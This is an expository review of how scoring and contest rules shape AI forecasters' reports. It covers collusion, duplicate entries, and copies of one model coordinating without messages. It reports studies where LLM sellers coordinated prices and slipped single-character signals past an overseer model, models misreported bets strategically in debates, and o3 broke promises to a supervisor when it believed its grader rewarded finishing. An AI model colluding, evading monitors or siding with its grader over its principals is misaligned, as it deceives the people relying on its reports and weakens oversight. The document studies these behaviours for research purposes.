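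Contestants can collude without knowing it. In Chun and Shachter's example, a web portal collects forecasts and submits their average in every forecaster's name. It then pays each forecaster what their honest report would have earned and keeps the rest. The portal makes a guaranteed profit without knowing anything about the event.

The company sees a consensus that doesn't exist, so it can't tell which candidate was more accurate, or that their disagreement is a reason to look for more evidence. It may not learn their average belief either, since the pair is sure to gain from any common report between about 0.684 and 0.707. It also can't easily prove collusion, because two candidates that discussed the evidence and honestly came to agree on 0.7 would submit the same reports.

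### Contracts that remove the sure gain

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper mechanism could prevent this. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, found one that works if every report stays at least a distance ε from 0 and 1. Let R be the sum of all the reports minus n/2. Contestant i receives

Rᵏ + k(x − rᵢ)Rᵏ⁻¹

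where k is an even number greater than (n + 2)/(2ε). A coalition's total payment then depends only on the sum of its reports, and changing that sum lowers the payment in one of the two outcomes.

With five contestants and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, k must exceed 35, and the researchers estimate that payments could reach about 10¹³. The principal can scale the payments down, but contestants whose reports average close to 0.5 would then earn almost nothing whatever they reported. The formula also can't be used to rank contestants, because when the average report is above 0.5, those with lower reports earn more than those with higher ones, even if the event happens.

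Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, removed the restriction on reports. In one version of their contract, contestant i receives

S(rᵢ, x) − (n − 1)² × S(average of the others' reports, x)

minus a small multiple of the probability that the others' average gave to the actual outcome. S is the quadratic score. If the company's other two candidates report 0.5, the allies' combined payment when the port closes is about −12.8, whether they report 0.6 and 0.8 or 0.7 twice. The company can add a constant to make the payments positive.

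These payments are bounded, but each depends mostly on the other contestants' reports. With four contestants, a contestant's own report can change its payment by at most 1, while the others' reports can change it by about 9. With 100 contestants, the others' reports can change it by about 9,800. The payments also don't add up to a fixed total, so the principal can't use them as chances of winning a single prize.

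The contract rules out only gains that are certain. Suppose all four candidates are sure that the port will close. If they all say so, each receives about −8 (1 for its own accuracy, minus 9 for the others'). If they all report a probability of 0, each expects to receive 0. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's doctoral thesis, uses this kind of example to define a stronger requirement, that no coalition should be able to misreport together in a way that every member expects to raise the group's total. The thesis leaves open whether any strictly proper rule can meet this requirement.

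Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to answer the question by matching contestants in random pairs and paying each its score minus its partner's. But the proof omits the case where allies are matched with outsiders. With four contestants, two of them allies, this happens two thirds of the time, and the allies then gain the full 0.02. Their average gain is therefore 0.013, the same as under ordinary relative scores.

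A principal willing to weaken the incentive for honesty has simpler options. Freeman and colleagues suggest paying everyone the score of the median report. A coalition then cannot guarantee itself a gain, and a contestant never does better by lying, though it does worse only when its report affects the median. Because this rule pays good and bad forecasters the same, they also propose combining a small share of it with a payment of 1 for any report on the correct side of 0.5. The combined rule pays clearly different amounts for reports of 0.4 and 0.6, but almost the same for 0.6 and 0.9.

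### Entering one model several times

A developer that enters the same model under several names doesn't need an agreement to collude, because it collects every copy's rewards. In a score-weighted lottery among ten equally good contestants, each has a 1/10 chance of winning. If one developer enters nine more copies of its model, it has ten of the nineteen entries, and its chance of winning rises to about 53%.

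Entering copies can help even a developer with a weak model. If the company's best candidate is again 0.05 per question ahead, multiplicative weights with η = 0.0125 picks it 27% of the time and each of the others 24%. If one of the weaker developers enters two more copies, that developer's chance of being picked doubles to 49%, and the best candidate's falls to 18%.

In a highest-score-wins contest, a developer with several entries gains only if they differ, because identical copies tie. In Paleka and colleagues' example with the hidden coin, a developer that owned both gamblers, one betting on heads and the other on tails, would beat the honest contestant about 86% of the time with 10 visible coins and 96% of the time with 100. With three big unknowns, such as an election, a strike and a storm season, eight entries could cover every combination. The developer would then deploy an entry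 that won because it was certain about outcomes nobody knew.

The lottery discourages these opposite bets because they lower the entries' average score. Lotteries can be abused by submitting many entries, and highest-score-wins contests by submitting varied ones.

### Limits on entry

The obvious remedy is to limit each developer to one entry, as Metaculus does for bots that can win money. The limit requires identity checks, and a developer could still enter through partners or subsidiaries.

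Entry fees are a poor way to deter duplicate entries in a lottery. With ten equal contestants, a second entry raises a developer's chance of winning from 1/10 to 2/11, so the fee would have to exceed 8.2% of the prize to make it unprofitable. An honest entrant expects to win 10% of the prize, so the fee would take most of that.

Requiring contestants to stake money works better. In a scheme by Lambert and colleagues that Chun and Shachter analyse, each contestant's payment and its influence on others' payments are proportional to its wager, so splitting one wager among several names has no effect. But richer developers have more influence, and separate contestants who disagree can still gain by averaging their reports.

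The principal could also allow several entries and group them by developer. If it counts only a developer's best entry, the developer still gains from entering opposite bets. If it averages the entries' scores, the developer with two gamblers in the coin example always loses to the honest contestant. In a lottery, the principal could give each developer the average weight of its entries. Nine extra copies would then leave the developer's chance of winning at 1/10.

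Grouping contestants by developer misses a case that is likely among AI forecasters, where unrelated developers build their agents on the same model. Grouping by model would treat those developers as one contestant even if they had done quite different work on search, prompts and data.

### Copies that reason alike

The proofs of truthfulness hold all other reports fixed while one contestant chooses what to report. This may be the wrong approach for copies with the same weights, instructions and evidence, because reasoning that leads one copy to misreport will probably lead the others to do the same, even if they don't communicate.

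Neyman and Roughgarden's contract protects the principal against sure gains by ordinary allies, but it can give copies of one model a strong reason to misreport. Suppose the four candidates are copies, all sure that the port will close. If a copy treats the other reports as fixed, its payoff is 1 higher when it reports a probability of 1 instead of 0. If it assumes the others will do whatever it does, it expects −8 for reporting honestly and 0 for lying, so it lies.

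Relative scores better preserve the incentive to be honest, provided that at least one contestant is not a copy. If all four contestants are copies that always report the same number, each scores 0 whatever that number is, so honesty has no advantage. If only three are copies, each copy receives one third of the difference between its score and the fourth contestant's. Honesty is then strictly best, though the penalty for misreporting is a third of its usual size.

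Real copies of one model aren't perfectly identical, because separate runs can reason differently and disagree. To place opposite bets, identical copies would need some way to decide which one takes which side. An entry number in the prompt would be enough, so the copies could coordinate this way even if they ran in isolation and couldn't exchange messages.

Training can produce joint misreporting without any copy reasoning about the others. An algorithm that rewards each copy for the group's total payment would push all of them towards reporting 0 in the example. An algorithm that rewards each copy only for its own payment would push them towards honesty, because it compares that copy's possible reports given whatever the others reported.

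### Evidence from AI sellers

The most direct evidence that AI agents collude comes from markets for goods. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran a 30-round auction with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each seller could sell one lot of metal per round. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. They told the agents to maximise profit and didn't mention collusion. In the basic version, the sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and could message one another.

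| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages, with a warning about monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

With messages, sellers asked for higher and more similar prices, and another model that read their private reasoning found more signs of coordination. But the difference in trade prices is uncertain, because the two 95% confidence intervals overlap and each condition had only ten sessions. The sellers also didn't profit from the messages. The figures imply roughly 43 sales per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150, so the higher asking prices seem to have prevented many trades.

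The effect of pressure is clearer but harder to interpret. The chief executive's message said that management tracked each agent's average sale price and would decommission agents with poor margins. The researchers acknowledge that a seller could satisfy management by holding out for a high price without coordinating with anyone.

Monitoring reduced coordination when there was no such pressure. An overseer model read the sellers' messages, and if it found strong evidence of collusion, they could send at most five characters at a time. Some sellers still signaled with single characters, such as a downward arrow that could mean "lower your price". A principal that lets its forecasters exchange even very short messages should therefore assume they can coordinate.

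### Evidence from learning traders

Traders can also collude by holding back information, which is closer to misreporting a probability. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that privately learn about an asset's value and trade on it repeatedly. Each trader used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays in each situation. The traders couldn't communicate, yet they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would, and so earned higher profits. Dou and colleagues found two ways in which this happens:

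- When prices are informative, the traders hold back as long as the last price moved only moderately. After a large move, which suggests that someone traded hard, they all trade aggressively for a while. This punishes cheating, although nobody programmed it.
- When prices are noisy, an aggressive trade sometimes does badly by chance. The algorithm then stops trying such trades and never learns that they pay well on average.

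Tran and Yu (*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, 2026) devised a test to tell these explanations apart. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cheat for one period, and compare its rival's behaviour in the two versions. In a trading market with two Q-learners, the agents moved 86% of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, but the rival never reacted to cheating and cheating was profitable, which fits the second explanation. With very little noise, the rival did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable.

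The loss of information is substantial in either case. In Tran and Yu's market, competitive trading by two informed traders would leave a third of the initial uncertainty about the asset's value, while trading 86% of the way from competition to a cartel would leave about 45%.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by having copies play each other. In one trading market, copies of a model with 0.6 billion parameters earned 15% more than competitors would, but each copy always ordered exactly the value stated in its prompt, even when it traded alone. In a pricing game, copies trained together ended close to the competitive price. Copies trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match price cuts. In four of nine training runs, pairs of these copies then kept prices near the monopoly level and made undercutting unprofitable. Only one of nine untrained models punished price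 cuts in the pricing game.

### From prices to probabilities

These results carry over only partly to forecasting. Sellers can all gain by raising prices together, because the buyers pay, but the chances of contestants for one prize always add up to one, so a coalition can gain only at the expense of outsiders. Forecasters are also scored against an outcome they usually can't change.

A subsidised prediction market differs from Dou and colleagues' market in a similar way. The traders in their market profit at the expense of others who trade without information, and earn more by keeping some of their own information out of the price. If all the traders under a market scoring rule colluded, they would want the final price to be as accurate as possible, because their combined profit depends on its accuracy, though they might conceal information until the last trade.

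Peer prediction is more exposed to collusion, because all the agents can gain by agreeing on false reports at the principal's expense. No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI forecasters take the sure gain that Chun and Shachter describe. A researcher could let two agents talk, reward them jointly, and compare their reports with the probabilities each gives privately afterwards. If the reports were closer together than the private probabilities, the agents would be colluding and not just persuading each other.

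## Whether AI agents respond to these incentives

The theory of truthful mechanisms assumes a contestant that picks whichever report earns it the most reward. An AI agent may not do this, and a reward can also change an agent's reports without the agent picking anything. There are three routes from a reward to a report:

- Reasoning: the agent knows what the principal will reward and chooses its report accordingly.
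- Training: an algorithm makes the kinds of report that scored well more likely. The agent doesn't need to know that a score exists.
- Selection: developers or users keep the agents that won and drop the others. No agent has to change at all.

The shipping company could keep its four candidates from reasoning their way to bold forecasts by not telling them how it will choose among them. That wouldn't help if a candidate's training had rewarded bold forecasts, or if the company then picked the boldest candidate.

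Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to choose forecasts for their effect on events, even if nobody trains it to. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A training method that keeps the best of many models, or competition between firms, might favour such a model. A model that learned only from past events, which it couldn't affect, might keep maximising its score after it realises that its forecasts now influence events. Finally, developers might build powerful models by some process other than the usual one of gradually adjusting a model's weights. These routes can combine, as in the third, where the model learns to score well in training and later finds a new way to do so by reasoning.

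### Telling an agent about the reward

Yamin and colleagues told models that their forecasts would be judged by squared error. DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5 changed their reports about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the standard prompt. Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, changed its reports much more. Because squared error rewards honesty, neither an honest model nor one that ignores rewards had a reason to change its reports, so the test can't distinguish between them.

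A better test changes which action is best for the agent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions that they could decline to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining earned nothing. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% when the penalty is 10 and 99% when it is 100. The models almost never declined, whatever the penalty. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%. Answering only when its stated confidence met the threshold would have reduced its average loss, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from 0.54 to 0.09. Explicitly telling it to use its confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

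More recent evidence suggests that stronger models do respond to payoffs. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice as a probability above which to act, as a comparison of how bad two mistakes are, and as a bet. For example, a threshold of 20% is equivalent to a missed case being four times as bad as a false alarm, or to a bet that pays 4 to 1. GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the right threshold in all three versions, while the much smaller Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off. The two studies used different tasks, and models may be especially reluctant to leave a question unanswered. But the older result doesn't justify assuming that a current model will ignore the rules of a contest.

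*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether fictional money improves forecasts. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others predicted which answers would be right. In the control runs, the predictors said only yes or no. In the betting runs, each predictor started with 1,000,000 coins, staked between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction at even odds, and was told to maximise its final balance. Prediction accuracy was 79.1% without bets and 81.5% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089, with nine runs of each kind).

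Predictors that placed bets improved more than the control runs as they saw results. Their accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first of four rounds to 87.2% in the last, while accuracy in the control runs rose from 79.4% to 82.3%. The difference in improvement was significant (p = 0.011), but nearly half of it came from the betting predictors' lower starting accuracy.

The stakes revealed more than the accuracy figures did:

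| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The predictors clearly had some ability to identify their safest predictions. But their stakes can't be read as probabilities, because even-odds bets don't form a proper scoring rule. To maximize its average balance, a predictor would have had to put the maximum on about ten of its surest predictions in the first round and almost nothing on the other 140, but the predictors spread their money much more widely. Predictors in the control runs were never asked for a probability, so we don't know whether asking for one would have worked just as well.

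Honest reporting was the best strategy in Todasco's game, but in a debate, a show of confidence might impress someone. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found signs of misreporting in debates where models bet on their own chances of winning. When the bets were public, they disagreed with the figure in the model's private reasoning 20.4% of the time, compared with 9.4% in the condition with the least disagreement. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were betting strategically. Strategic misreporting therefore seems to occur without any training for it, though the size of the effect is uncertain because at most half of the private reasoning contained a figure to compare.

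### Training on a score

Training can shape the reports of a model whose prompt never mentions a score. Developers have trained models on zero-sum scores and peer prediction scores as well as on ordinary proper scores. Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five strictly proper rules shows that rules with the same honest optimum can still produce different forecasters. Here are their results on held-out questions:

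| Training score | Average squared error | Ranking ability | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Quadratic | 0.165 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Extra weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Extra weight near one half | 0.173 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.725 | 663 |

Ranking ability is the probability that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't. The logarithmic and quadratic versions had almost the same squared error, but the logarithmic version's forecasts had less random scatter, while the quadratic version's made more use of relevant information. This contrast remained when the researchers repeated the training with three different random seeds, although small differences in overall performance depended on the seed. A company that acts on single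 forecasts might therefore prefer the logarithmic version, and one that averages many forecasts might prefer the quadratic one.

One likely reason is that the scoring rules weight the same improvement differently. If an event happens, moving a report from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the logarithmic score about seven times as much as moving it from 0.50 to 0.55, but raises the quadratic score only about twice as much. With unlimited training this wouldn't matter, but a model trained for 200 steps, as these were, improves most where the rewards differ most.

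Ye and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss that a score can reduce. The information gap comes from missing some of the available evidence, and the reporting gap comes from reporting a probability other than the one supported by the evidence the agent found. Suppose the articles an agent has read support a probability of 0.7, and the ones it missed were equally likely to move this to 0.5 or 0.9. If the agent reports 0.6, its information gap under the quadratic score is 0.2², or 0.04, and its reporting gap is 0.1², or 0.01. Its expected loss is therefore 0.05 higher than that of the best possible forecast.

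Their agent, AlphaBet, searches a news archive and forecasts each event on several dates. Training reduced its squared error, summed over all the possible answers, from 0.731 to 0.626. To find out why, the researchers gave the articles found by the trained and untrained agents to several models that couldn't search. Every model's error was 0.011 to 0.016 lower with the trained agent's articles. But when both agents read the same articles, the trained agent's error was about 0.06 lower. Training had mainly changed how the agent turned evidence into a probability, which a badly designed reward would also distort.

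### How dividing by the spread rewards overconfidence

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that the training algorithm GRPO makes models overconfident about yes-or-no events because it divides by the spread of the group's scores. GRPO also subtracts the group's average score, which is harmless.

For example, suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model produces a group of two forecasts, 0.65 and 0.75. The algorithm compares them using the logarithmic score.

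1. If the event happens, the bolder report scores 0.14 more. If it doesn't, the bolder report scores 0.34 less.
2. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss almost cancel (0.100 against 0.101), so without the division the model stays near 0.7.
3. Dividing by the spread turns both differences into the same number. The better report always gets +1 and the worse one −1.
4. The bolder report now expects 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training pushes the model towards higher reports. The same thing happens at the next step, until the model reaches the highest probability it can report.

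With two forecasts, dividing relative scores by their spread turns them into a contest for a single prize. Larger groups don't match such a contest exactly, but the bias is similar. When reports cluster above 0.5, their scores spread out more if the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data with known probabilities. The model trained with division by the spread reported 0.99 whenever the true probability was above one half and 0.01 whenever it was below. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a group of others. Its average calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Two other algorithms without the division also kept the error at or below 0.04. One of them, RLOO, subtracts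 the average score of the other forecasts, so it trains on exactly the relative score. About two thirds of the yes-or-no predictions were right under every method.

AlphaBet, the closest thing to a reply, supports the finding. Ye and colleagues trained a model with 106 billion parameters, using the quadratic score in one experiment and the logarithmic score in another. In both, the division made the probabilities too extreme, and the forecasts got steadily worse as training continued. Turtel and colleagues left out the division for this reason. They also dropped a common penalty for drifting away from the original model, because it makes the model trade forecast quality against staying close to the original.

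### Keeping the agents that won

Selection can favour misreporting even among agents with fixed habits. Suppose a developer has a large population of forecasters, all of which know that each event has a probability of 0.7. Nine in ten always report 0.7, and the rest always report 1. The developer pairs them at random, gives each pair its own event, and replaces the lower scorer with a copy of the higher scorer.

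When an honest forecaster is paired with one that rounds up, the honest one loses if the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The share of forecasters that round up therefore grows from 10% to about 50% after six rounds and 85% after ten, even though no forecaster plans anything or changes its reports. A habit spreads according to its chance of winning, the same quantity that a strategic contestant in a single-prize contest tries to maximise.

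If the developer instead chose each survivor by a score-weighted lottery, forecasters that round up would survive only 45.5% of these meetings, and their share would fall from 10% to about 4% after ten rounds. Asking more questions before each choice also helps if the questions are independent. With ten questions per pair, the honest forecaster would have the higher total 85% of the time. If a single event, such as a strike or an election, settled all ten, the honest forecaster would again lose 70% of the time.

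No published experiment appears to have run this kind of selection on AI forecasters, so its strength in practice is unknown. Developers who try many prompts and keep the one with the best leaderboard result do something similar, though usually for only a few rounds.

Selection might also produce agents that want to win. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking AI plausible should also take seriously several similar motivations, which carry different risks. A forecasting agent, for example, might want the company to deploy it again.

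### What counts as the agent's belief

To show that an agent misreported, a researcher needs a measure of its belief other than the report. The obvious choice is the probability it states in a neutral setting, but weak models are bad at stating probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The probabilities these models assign to possible next words distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones much better. According to a review cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), stated confidence is generally less reliable than next-word probabilities and more often too high.

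Reading a model's internal activations doesn't settle what it believes either. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found one internal signal that tracks whether the model is right and another that tracks the confidence it will state. The two signals lay in unrelated directions, so a researcher has to decide which one to treat as the model's belief.

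Two runs of the same model can also give different probabilities without either being a misreport. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probabilities usually predicted its decisions better when both followed the same chain of reasoning than when they followed different ones. To catch a misreport, a researcher should therefore question the agent after it has reasoned, or compare averages over many runs.

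Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by 16% on average for heart disease. For GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning, the average reduction across all four tasks was 5%. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the models' stated confidence contained useful information that their decisions did not reflect.

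Consistency checks test whether an agent's probabilities fit together. If an agent gives a storm a 0.2 chance, and gives a port closure a 0.9 chance in a storm and a 0.1 chance otherwise, its overall probability of a closure should be 0.26. Yamin and colleagues ran checks like this on patients' attributes, and the models typically made much larger errors than a simple statistical model. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities didn't necessarily do well on these checks. A failed check shows that something is wrong with the probabilities, but not that the agent misreported them. Yamin and colleagues also note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass their tests of whether decisions match stated probabilities.

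A researcher can avoid much of this difficulty by changing only the incentive. If a model's reports differ systematically depending on whether it thinks the top score wins everything or its average score matters, it is responding to the incentive. The researcher doesn't need to know which report, if either, matches the model's belief.

### Agents that side with their grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this approach outside forecasting in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other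 set reversed these preferences.

The documents needed to describe what the developers wanted as well as what the grader preferred, because a model might otherwise have assumed that the two were the same. The researchers also needed to keep the grader's preference out of the prompt, since a capable model might have recognised a test and behaved accordingly.

The models then did a coding task that they needed a certain editing tool to finish, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The researchers compared early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

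| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and many more when it believed the opposite.

Another experiment used harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and European law. The results changed much less during training when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so it is unlikely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on some tests but doubtful on others. o3 is now an old model, but there are signs of the same tendency in newer ones.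 Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned.

None of these tasks asked for a probability, so applying the results to forecasting requires an extra inference. A reward-seeking forecaster would closely resemble the contestant that the theory assumes. It would report its belief under a relative score or a score-weighted lottery if it understood the rules. Under a single prize, it would extremise or hedge. If it wrongly believed that the principal preferred confident answers, it might exaggerate even under a proper scoring rule.

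Under a truthful mechanism, an honest forecaster and a reward-seeking one would submit the same reports, because honest reporting maximizes expected reward. The shipping company therefore couldn't tell them apart, even after a year of well-calibrated forecasts. If it then announced that the best of the four candidates would win a permanent contract, only the reward-seeking forecaster would change its reports.
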